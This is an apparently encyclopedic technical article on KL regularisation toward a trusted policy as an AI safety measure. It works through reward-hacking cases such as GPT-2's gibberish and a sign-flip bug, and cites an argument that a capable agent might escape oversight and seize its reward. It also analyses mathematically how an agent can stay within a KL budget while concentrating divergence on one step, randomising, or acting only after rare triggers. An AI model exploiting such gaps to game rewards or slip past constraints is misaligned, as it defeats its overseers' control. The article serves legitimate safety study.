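# KL Regularisation to a Trusted Policy as a Safety Mechanism in Reinforcement Learning

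## Imperfect rewards, trusted policies and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. KL regularisation restrains the program by penalising it during training for departing from some reference behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, measures the size of the departure. Engineers widely use the technique to train language models. AI safety researchers have also studied it as a safeguard, reasoning that a program held close to behaviour people already trust has little opportunity to do something disastrous.

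An agent is a program that, at each step, takes an action, receives an observation and collects a reward, which is a number that a scoring rule assigns to what just happened. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action after each history of past actions and observations. An episode is a series of steps, such as one game or one conversation, and training adjusts the agent's policy to raise the expected total reward per episode. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the history is the text so far, and an episode is usually one complete reply.

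### How a nearly correct reward goes wrong

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about (their true utility), so they train the agent on a proxy reward that mostly agrees with it. That agreement describes the situations that ordinary behaviour leads to, and training moves the agent away from ordinary behaviour. Suppose a scoring rule misjudges one text in a million, giving it top marks. A writer who ignores the scores will almost never produce such a text, but an agent that has searched long enough for top marks may produce nothing else.

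In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded OpenAI's language model GPT-2 for continuing passages of fiction in a positive tone. As a controlled test, they took the reward from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. With this reward and no restraint, GPT-2 learned to continue passage after passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", including one about a man who might have been aboard an aircraft that exploded. The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. It presumably did a decent job on actual reviews, but no reviewer writes like this, so its training data gave it little chance to learn that such text is worthless.

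Gibberish is harmless, but the same process could be dangerous in a more capable agent. The central theoretical work on this concern is *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). It cites a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximising a function of only some of the things people value can, in plausible settings, leave the rest arbitrarily bad. It also cites an argument that a sufficiently capable agent would have an incentive to escape human oversight and take control of the process that sets its reward. That argument needs several assumptions, including that the agent's available actions make this possible. If the argument is right, a near-maximal proxy reward is itself a bad sign.

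### "Don't do anything I wouldn't do"

One response to an imperfect reward is to repair it, which requires designers to foresee its mistakes. The "don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposal instead leaves the reward imperfect and keeps the agent close to a policy that already avoids the harm. Designers can then do without a list of forbidden acts, as long as they have someone whose behavior they trust and a way to measure how close the agent stays to it.

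Cohen and colleagues call a policy "trusted" if it can be relied on to avoid the "particular bad outcomes" at issue, even if it is flawed in other respects. In their formal setting, the trusted policy, written τ, takes the first stretch of actions in the agent's history, and their example of such a policy is a random sample of humans. Suppose a group of clerks answer customers' messages slowly, get some answers wrong and are sometimes rude, but never use the office account to email the White House. They are a trusted policy with respect to emailing the White House. An agent held close to them should also avoid sending such emails, but it will be fairly close to them in slowness and mistakes too. Cohen and colleagues openly accept that the method gives up the policies with the highest reward.

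The reference policy, written β, is the policy that designers actually keep the agent close to. It can be the trusted policy itself. In language-model training, it is usually what *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as a frozen copy of the model from which training started. That model learned by predicting text that people wrote, so it imitates people, and the KL divergence is calculated using this imitator rather than the people themselves.

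### KL divergence

For two policies π and ρ that face the same history, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability and ρ's, then averages these logarithms with actions drawn from π. The unit under natural logarithms is the nat; a bit is about 0.693 nats. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Cohen and colleagues offer a helpful reading of it. Imagine an observer who sees the actions and wonders which of the two policies produced them. If π did, KL(π‖ρ) is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to get.

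Take a clerk who has two options when a refund request arrives, to forward it to a manager or to pay at once. The clerk forwards 99 requests in 100 and pays one. An agent does each half the time. Then

KL(agent‖clerk) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(clerk‖agent) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.64 nats.

The order of the arguments matters, so KL divergence is no distance in the ordinary sense. It matters more as immediate payment becomes rarer under the clerk's policy while the agent still pays half the time:

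| Clerk's probability of paying at once | KL(agent‖clerk), nats | KL(clerk‖agent), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| never | infinite | 0.69 |

In the bottom row, the agent does something the clerk never does, so the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator and KL(agent‖clerk) is infinite. It would be infinite even if the agent paid immediately only one time in a billion. So if an outcome is impossible under the reference policy, it is also impossible under any policy with finite KL divergence from it, which is a large part of why Cohen and colleagues prefer this measure for safety.

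The measure is also sensitive to rare actions short of that extreme. If an agent raises the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.51, the divergence is about 0.0002 nats. If it raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the divergence is about 0.15 nats, roughly 750 times as much. A measure that subtracted one probability from the other would give about 0.01 in both cases.

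The probabilities of successive actions in an episode multiply, so their logarithms add, and the divergence of the whole episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. For ten refund requests, each handled as in the first row of the table, the total is about 16 nats. When the environment responds to the agent's actions, Cohen and colleagues take the maximum over every sequence of observations the agent might receive, so a cap on the divergence holds whatever the agent observes. They also treat the agent's lifetime as one episode, so the cap covers everything it will do up to some horizon.

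### The two directions

KL(agent‖reference) is the log ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. An action that is rare under the reference contributes a large logarithm each time the agent takes it, so penalising this quantity discourages novelty. The penalty is small when the agent merely omits something the reference occasionally does. For example, an agent that forwards every refund request, and so never makes the clerk's occasional immediate payment, has a KL of only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats.

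Training an imitator β to copy the trusted policy τ reduces a different quantity, KL(τ‖β). The imitator learns from a record of the trusted policy's actions, and training raises the probabilities it gives to those actions by minimising the average of −ln β(a), with a drawn from τ. This average equals KL(τ‖β) plus the entropy of τ, a measure of how unpredictable the trusted policy is. The imitator does not affect the entropy, so training can reduce only the KL term. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the ordinary supervised training of language models in the same way, as minimising the divergence from the training data to the model.

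In training, KL(clerk‖imitator) penalises the imitator heavily for leaving out actions the clerk takes, but only slightly for giving a small probability to actions the clerk never takes. The divergence is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to an action the clerk does take. If the clerk never pays at once and the imitator gives that action a probability of 0.01, KL(clerk‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats, while KL(imitator‖clerk) is infinite. An imitator can therefore score very well in training and still allow some actions that the trusted policy rules out. Cohen and colleagues identify this as the weakness of learned references.

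Many papers call one direction of the KL divergence "forward" and the other "reverse", but they use the labels inconsistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses "forward" for KL(policy‖reference), whereas Korbak and colleagues use "reverse" for a divergence that is also averaged over the trained policy's outputs. It is safer to write out the order of the arguments.

### Origins of the method

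Maximising reward while penalising deviation from a prior policy comes from control theory, where it is called KL control. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy, and then trained a second network to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen copy. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs, and the new training reduced that to nearly zero. They also trained a network on the music rules alone, and the frozen copy gave its melodies about the same probability as notes picked at random.

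Distrust of the reward was already one of their reasons, since they wrote that hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Their second experiment supported this. They rewarded a network for writing the formulas of drug-like molecules, and found that it could exploit the reward by writing "N" repeatedly or a long chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties against both by hand. Even then, the finished model favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, partly because carbon was also common in the original data, and staying close to the data does not prevent a bias already present in it.

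*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) extended KL control to chat systems that learned from a fixed set of conversations. Such a system cannot test its value estimates by trying actions, and it tends to overestimate the value of actions that the data barely cover. The KL penalty has two parts. One rewards actions that are likely under the prior model, which keeps the replies realistic, and the other rewards entropy in the agent's own policy, which keeps them varied.

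The version that most later work followed is the one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and then trained GPT-2 on

r(x, y) − λ · ln( π(y|x) / β(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the continuation, r the reward model's score and λ the penalty coefficient. Averaged over the agent's continuations, this is the expected reward minus λ times KL(agent‖reference), an objective whose best policy has a simple closed form. On the two style tasks they adjusted λ during training to keep the divergence near a target, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, over continuations of 24 tokens. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same penalty on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant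 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which applied the approach to a general assistant, the divergence also served as a gauge of how far training had gone. By 2024 Cohen and colleagues could write that all cutting-edge language models were agents of this type, with ChatGPT the best-known case. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents the penalty as typical of training from human feedback, and gives as the reason that the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

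### Fluency and diversity

The KL penalty has always served purposes besides safety. Ziegler and colleagues noted that it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. On the style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because people judged only the style, leaving the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus, GPT-2's output was more varied but still gibberish.

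Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model would need the penalty even if the reward were perfect. Reward maximisation alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a handful of texts if several tie, and a model that always gives the same answer is undesirable even if the answer is good. The penalty can also improve training. In tests that *SuperHF* (2023) reports, training without a penalty ended with an average reward of −2.86, a coefficient of 0.2 raised it to −1.85, and larger coefficients lowered it again somewhat. The paper attributes the poor results at low coefficients to unstable training. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead treats the penalty mainly as a restraint on learning, and proposes weighting it by how certain the pretrained model is, so that the agent can explore more freely where that model is unsure.

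A KL penalty can serve these purposes without making the model safe, as an accident during the GPT-2 experiments shows. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. The penalty had kept the output fluent, as intended. But the reference policy had learned from web pages and books, some of which presumably contain sexually explicit passages, so it could not be trusted to prevent this outcome.

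## How the KL penalty and the KL budget shape a policy

The KL penalty is part of the objective the agent maximises, so one can calculate the policy that perfect training would produce, including the probability that policy gives to any action the proxy reward overrates.

### The best policy under a penalty

Let x be an action, or a whole reply if the episode is a single reply. With reference policy β and penalty coefficient λ, the agent maximises

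J(π) = E[r(x)] − λ · KL(π‖β),

where the average E runs over x drawn from the agent's own policy π. Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) · [ r(x) − λ ln( π(x) / β(x) ) ] = −λ Σₓ π(x) · ln( π(x) / ( β(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) ) ).

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence, but the quantities β(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy,

π*(x) = β(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

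and the objective becomes

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and its score is λ ln Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. The proof requires Z to be finite, and Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this always holds if the reward has an upper bound.

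*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, showing along the way that r(x) − λ ln(π(x)/β(x)) has the same value for every x at the optimum. An action with a high reward therefore becomes more frequent until its penalty cancels its extra reward. Physicists call π* a Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

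### A reward hack with one chance in ten thousand

Suppose an agent that answers customers' complaints has three possible replies. The reference policy sends a standard reply with probability 0.9, a tailored reply with probability 0.0999, and a worthless reply with probability 0.0001. Their proxy rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 1, respectively. The worthless reply is a reward hack because its score is high only due to an error in the reward model.

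At λ = 0.1, the three values of β(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) are 0.9·e⁵ ≈ 133.6, 0.0999·e⁶ ≈ 40.3 and 0.0001·e¹⁰ ≈ 2.2. They sum to about 176.1, so the hack gets 2.2/176.1, or about 1.3% of the probability. Other coefficients give:

| Penalty coefficient λ | Standard reply | Tailored reply | Hack | Expected proxy reward | KL(π*‖β), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy, no training | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.51 | 0 |
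| 0.2 | 84% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 19% | 57% | 0.81 | 4.77 |
| 0.025 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 9.21 |

Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the hack from a rare reply to the most common one. Under the reference, the odds of the hack against the standard reply are 1/9,000. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5/λ), where 0.5 is the difference in reward. Halving λ squares this factor, raising it from about 148 to about 22,000. The hack becomes more likely than the standard reply when λ falls below about 0.055. Making the hack a thousand times rarer under the reference would lower this threshold only to λ ≈ 0.031, a small gain in safety.

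No coefficient selects only the tailored reply, the one improvement the designers would welcome. Its share peaks at about 29%, near λ = 0.065, where the hack's share is already about 14%.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/λ) is the strength of the evidence for x, and π* is the posterior. Their appendix makes this literal for rewards that are never above zero, by treating exp(r(x)) as the probability that x meets some standard. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at λ = 1 the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive, which a designer might want.

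The customer-service example fits this reading, because subtracting 1 from every reward leaves π* unchanged and makes all the rewards zero or negative. At λ = 0.1, the reward is evidence that favours the hack over the standard reply by a factor of 148, but the prior odds are 9,000 to one against the hack, so the standard reply remains more likely. Halving λ to 0.05 is like counting the same evidence twice, and the posterior odds then favour the hack by more than two to one.

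The reward model is wrong about the hack, and Bayes' rule cannot correct false evidence. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target policy from the problem of approximating it. Under this distinction, the hack's 57% is a fault in the target, so a better training algorithm would only reproduce it more accurately. They admit that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing training settings, which include the penalty coefficient.

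Weak training can produce a policy that looks safe even when the optimal policy π* is not. By the last formula for J, a policy π scores exactly λ·KL(π‖π*) below the best possible score. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the multi-step version, in which the shortfall is λ times the expected sum of the per-step divergences from π*. At λ = 0.05, the best policy scores 0.567, and the best policy that never uses the hack scores 0.525. A training run could easily stop at the second policy and look safe. A more thorough run with the same reward, reference and coefficient would then produce a policy that uses the hack most of the time.

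### Penalty and budget

With a KL penalty, the designers fix the penalty per unit of divergence, and the agent's optimisation determines how far the policy diverges. With a KL budget, the designers limit the divergence directly, and the agent maximises E[r] subject to KL(π‖β) ≤ Δ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the solution is again unique and has the same form, β(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z. Here λ is the value at which the divergence equals Δ.

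If π* for some λ has a divergence of exactly Δ, then no policy within the budget achieves more reward than π*. A policy that did would have a higher J, since its penalty would be no larger, and this is impossible because π* maximises J.

Every trained policy in the table is therefore also the solution to a budget problem. A budget of 0.12 nats gives the policy for λ = 0.1, and 4.77 nats gives the policy for λ = 0.05. A budget of 1 nat corresponds to λ ≈ 0.066 and gives the hack a probability of about 13%. A budget above 9.21 nats does not constrain the policy in this example, because always choosing the hack produces a KL divergence of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats.

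A penalty and a budget that produce the same policy now may produce different ones when the reward changes, or when the agent finds a better way to exploit it. Suppose the worthless text is refined to score 2 instead of 1. With the penalty still at λ = 0.1, the hack's share jumps from 1.3% to 99.6%, and the divergence rises from 0.12 nats to over 9. Under a budget of 0.12 nats, the hack's share rises only to about 2.5%, because the λ implied by the budget increases to about 0.27. This budget keeps the hack's share below 3% no matter how high its score climbs.

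One could instead raise the penalty coefficient λ in advance. Holding the improved hack near 1.3% requires a λ of about 0.3, which lowers the tailored reply from 23% to about 13%. A penalty strong enough for the worst exploit therefore also suppresses modest, legitimate improvements, including those the agent might learn long before it finds any exploit.

Cohen and colleagues ran into both difficulties when they fine-tuned a language model. They began with the usual fixed penalty on the divergence at each token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. They report this as a tuning difficulty in their own attempts and do not prove that no constant would have worked. The adjustable λ of Ziegler and colleagues eases the problem, but its target divergence is not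 a hard limit.

Cohen and colleagues switched to a budget for the whole episode and built it into the network. For each token, the network outputs a proposed distribution and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. A binary search then finds the mixture of the proposal and the reference distribution whose divergence from the reference matches that share of the budget. If the proposal itself diverges by less than that, the agent uses it unmixed. After the agent picks a token a, the program subtracts ln(π(a)/β(a)) from the remaining budget. The budget increases if the agent gave that token a lower probability than the reference did, because the logarithm is then negative.

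Best-of-n sampling gives a rough sense of the size of a KL budget. It draws n replies from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its divergence from the reference is at most ln n, which suggests comparing a budget of Δ nats to choosing the best of exp(Δ) samples. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling and reward maximisation under a KL budget approach each other as replies grow longer, if the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend this result to tokens that depend on the preceding context, with a reward that is still a sum of local terms.

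The comparison can mislead outside those conditions. In the customer-service example, 4.77 nats corresponds to about 118 samples. A set of 118 replies from the reference has about a 1.2% chance of including the hack, whereas the best policy within the budget uses it 57% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 8,500 samples to match that, because it can select a rare reply only after drawing it by chance, while a trained agent can use most of its budget to make that one reply common.

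### Saving the budget for one moment

Mathematicians call the step-by-step addition of divergences the chain rule. With hₜ for the history before the action at step t, and for any fixed sequence of observations, it is

KL(whole episode) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|hₜ) ‖ β(·|hₜ) ) ],

with the average taken over the agent's own actions. A fixed penalty per token is therefore the same thing as a penalty on the whole reply with the same coefficient. This is also why it is harmless that, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, observes, many programs for training language models treat a complete reply as a single action.

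The best policy for many steps follows from the formula for one. At the last step, the agent multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/λ), as before. At each earlier step, it replaces r with the action's value, which is the expected reward from that action to the end of the episode, minus later penalties. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the optimal policy by this kind of backward calculation. An action that earns nothing itself can therefore become much more likely because it leads to a reward hack several steps later.

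The chain rule constrains only the total, and the agent is free to choose when to diverge. Splitting the sum at step t gives

KL(steps k to m) = KL(steps k to t−1) + E[ KL(steps t to m) ].

An agent that copies the reference policy exactly until step t accumulates no KL divergence before then, so it still has its entire KL budget at step t. Cohen and colleagues point out that waiting like this is a valid strategy for an agent under a KL constraint if the task is not urgent.

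A budget of 10 nats for an episode of 1,000 tokens averages 0.01 nats per token. Spread evenly, it allows only small changes, such as raising a token's probability from 50% to about 57% at each step. If the agent uses the whole budget on one token, it can take with certainty an action to which the reference policy gives a probability of 1 in 22,026, since ln 22,026 ≈ 10. The average is still 0.01 nats per token. In an episode of 10,000 tokens, the same action would bring the average to only 0.001 nats, so a longer episode looks safer by this measure even though it permits the same action. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to think about the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. Their own agents used much of their budget early to switch to a simple behaviour that added little divergence as it continued.

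Whether the best policy concentrates its KL budget on a few tokens depends on the reward. Yang and colleagues consider independent tokens with additive rewards, where the best policy divides the budget equally among the tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar find something similar for tokens that depend on their context. In their setting, the best policy changes from step to step even if the reference does not, but in long sequences it settles into a nearly constant pattern except near the end.

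If an agent has a total KL budget of 4.8 nats for forty customer complaints, each with the rewards from the original example, it maximises its expected reward by using 0.12 nats on each. The hack then has about a 1.3% chance of occurring in each reply and a 40% chance of occurring at least once. If the hack instead raises the reward for only one of the forty complaints, and the reward is otherwise the same for every reply, the agent copies the reference in the other 39 cases and puts the whole budget into that one. It then uses the hack there with a probability of about 57%. If a single use would be a disaster, both results are unacceptable, and dividing the budget evenly is only somewhat less bad.

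A separate cap on each step would prevent the agent from saving unused KL budget for later steps. With a cap of 0.01 nats per step, the agent could raise an action's probability from 1 in 22,026 to only about 0.3% at any step. But it could do this at every step, so the total KL allowed would grow with episode length, reaching 100 nats after 10,000 steps.

### The maximum over observations

An agent's average divergence can also be small if it diverges greatly, but only after a rare event in the environment. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like the reference unless it receives a certain message, which arrives in one episode in a thousand, and then diverges by 50 nats. Its divergence averaged over episodes is only 0.05 nats.

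The maximum over observations in Cohen and colleagues' definition removes this discount. For a starting history hₖ and a horizon m, the full definition is

KL(π‖β) = max over oₖ…oₘ of Σ over aₖ…aₘ of P(a) · ln( P(a) / B(a) ),

where P(a) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|hₜ) and B(a) = ∏ₜ β(aₜ|hₜ), with both products running from t = k to m. In words, one fixes a sequence of future observations and multiplies the probabilities that each policy gives to a sequence of actions. One then averages the log-ratio over the sequences of actions the agent might take, and finally picks the observations that make this average largest. For the agent with the trigger message the result is 50 nats, however rarely the message arrives, so a budget of 10 nats would forbid the behaviour.

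The definition still averages over the agent's own actions, so an agent can stay within the budget by randomising. With a budget of 10 nats, about one time in a hundred it can take a course of action that would use roughly 1,000 nats if it took it every time.

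## What closeness to a trusted policy guarantees

In the most favourable case for the method, the designers can hold the agent close to the trusted policy itself, with no imitator in between, so that β = τ. This case is useful for finding out how much the method can guarantee, but developers of language models rarely have this option, since nobody can look up the probability that a group of people would write a given sentence.

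Let A be a bad outcome, such as "the agent emails the White House at some point in the episode". Let p be the probability of A under the trusted policy τ, and q its probability under the agent's policy π. The designers know that KL(π‖τ) is at most b nats and want to know how large q can be.

### Outcomes the trusted policy rules out

If the trusted policy gives an outcome probability p = 0, then any policy within a finite KL budget b of it also gives that outcome probability q = 0. For example, if the trusted policy is a clerk who never pays a refund at once, the new policy will never do so either, whether the budget is one nat or a million.

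This protection applies only if the trusted policy gives an act a probability of exactly zero, which no record of behaviour can establish. If a million logged replies include no email to the White House, the true probability could still be as high as three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. Acts that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. For example, one clerk looks up customers' addresses and another posts letters. If there is any chance that the clerks do these things in the harmful order, a finite divergence permits the combination.

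### How far a rare outcome can rise

For outcomes that are merely rare, one can start from the reading of KL divergence as expected evidence. An observer who sees everything the agent does can expect at most b nats of evidence that the agent, and not the trusted policy, is acting. Someone who learns only whether A happened sees less, and so cannot expect more evidence. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is therefore at most b as well:

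q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ b.

To get a formula for q, rewrite the left-hand side as

q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) − H(q),

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, so one can drop it. The entropy is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. What remains is q ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ b, or

q ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

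Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove this bound in *Fano's inequality for random variables* while deriving results about statistical estimation. They also show that the first inequality holds for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, so A can be a matter of degree, such as the damage done as a fraction of the worst possible damage. In that case, p and q are the averages of A under each policy.

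For an outcome with a probability of one in a billion, ln(1/p) is about 20.7. With b = 1, the formula gives 8.2%, while the exact limit, found by solving the original inequality numerically, is 5.9%. With b = 10, both values are about 52%. The table shows the exact limits for other cases.

| Probability under the trusted policy | b = 0.1 nats | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | no limit | no limit |
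| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | no limit |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |

"No limit" means that the agent can bring about the outcome every time and stay within the allowed KL divergence. Making the outcome rarer under the trusted policy lowers the agent's limit surprisingly little, because the bound depends on p only through its logarithm. If the outcome's probability among the clerks falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the agent's limit at 1 nat falls only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

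An agent can reach these limits by bringing about A with probability q and otherwise behaving exactly as the clerks do when A does not happen. Its divergence from the clerks equals the left-hand side of the first inequality, so it can raise q until the divergence reaches the budget. If the proxy reward is high for A and uniformly lower for everything else, this is the best policy within the budget, and competent training should find it. The customer-service example comes close to the limit. Its reward hack has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference, so the limit at 1 nat is 15.5%. The best policy used the hack about 13% of the time and used the rest of the budget for the tailored reply.

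Cohen and colleagues make too strong a general claim when they write in their introduction that, if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, a KL constraint ensures they "remain very unlikely". Their own agents have KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats, at which an outcome with a probability of one in a billion under the base policy can rise to 52% and 97%, respectively. Keeping that outcome below one in a thousand would require a budget of about 0.013 nats, and below one in a million, about 6 millionths of a nat.

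The claim is right if a disaster requires a long series of unlikely steps. At 10 nats, the bound keeps q below 1% if p is below about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁶, or one in 10⁴³⁷. That seems absurdly low for a single act, but a long course of action can be that improbable. For example, the disaster might require 146 steps, each of which the trusted policy would take only one time in a thousand even after taking all the previous ones. This condition is demanding, because a person who has begun something out of character often carries on with it. Later steps may likewise be quite probable once the first few have happened, and the constraint's protection then depends on how improbable those first few are.

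The derivation also assumes that b caps the divergence between complete histories in the environment the agent faces. Cohen and colleagues' definition takes the maximum over fixed sequences of observations, which can be smaller when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent picks one of a hundred greetings uniformly at random, as the clerks do, then diverges from them by 50 nats if the customer repeats the greeting. Any fixed reply matches at most one of the hundred greetings, so the definition gives 0.5 nats, but the divergence is 50 nats with a customer who always repeats the greeting. The guarantee for impossible outcomes still holds, because a single forbidden history makes the divergence infinite for its own sequence of observations.

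### Pinsker's inequality

The best-known bound of this kind is Pinsker's inequality, which concerns the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality puts it at no more than √(b/2), so

q ≤ p + √(b/2).

The bound √(b/2) in Pinsker's inequality reaches 1 at b = 2 nats, so from there on it doesn't limit how much a probability can increase. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) calls the inequality vacuous from 2 nats upwards and lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as a sharper alternative in that range. That inequality replaces √(b/2) with √(1 − e⁻ᵇ), which always stays below 1, but at 10 nats it still allows an increase of 99.998 percentage points.

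Pinsker's inequality is weak for rare outcomes even at small budgets. At 1 nat it allows the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to rise to 71%, while the exact limit is 5.9%. At 0.01 nats it allows 7%, while the exact limit is about 0.08%. Both inequalities ignore the fact that A is rare. They have to hold for every event, including one that happens half the time, whose probability can change a lot with little KL divergence. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the inequality for yes-or-no distributions is always at least as tight as its simplifications and can be solved numerically. There is therefore little reason to use anything else for a safety calculation.

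### Quantilizers

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it can be moderate even when one of the ratios is enormous. When the agent chooses A, as it does 52% of the time, its probability for that action is about 500 million times the trusted policy's, a log-ratio of 20. The log-ratio is slightly negative the other 48% of the time, and the average comes to 10. A designer worried about rare disasters might prefer to limit the largest ratio.

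Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with this property, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f of the distribution, weighted by those likelihoods. With f = 0.1, it behaves like a person does in the tenth of their attempts that the proxy reward ranks highest.

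*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formal definition in which each action above the cut-off gets its reference probability divided by f, each action below it gets zero, and an action on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. No action's probability therefore grows by more than a factor of 1/f, and neither does any outcome's, since an outcome's probability is a sum over actions. The log-ratio is at most ln(1/f), so the KL divergence is too.

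At f = e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, the divergence is at most 10 nats. The probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome can then rise to about 2 in 100,000, whereas a general policy with the same divergence can raise it to 52%. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because if an outcome has probability p under the reference, the chance that n draws include it is at most np. This is why best-of-n used the hack so much less than the best policy within the corresponding KL budget.

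In the customer-service example, the tailored reply and the hack together make up exactly 10% of the reference policy. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 therefore sends the tailored reply 99.9% of the time and uses the hack 0.1% of the time. Its divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The best policy with the same KL budget uses the hack about 29% of the time, and no penalty coefficient raises the tailored reply above 29%. With smaller f, the quantilizer uses the hack more often, 10% of the time at f = 0.001 and always at f = 0.0001 or below.

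Taylor proved that, for any non-negative cost function over actions, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/f times that of the reference, or ten times for f = 0.1. She also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A guarantee for every such cost function means that no action can be more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference. The way to maximise utility within this limit is to give the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which produces the top fraction f of the reference.

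The guaranteed bound is a multiple of the trusted policy's cost, so it is reassuring only if that cost is small. At f = e⁻¹⁰, any fault that the clerks commit more than once in 22,000 replies can appear in every reply.

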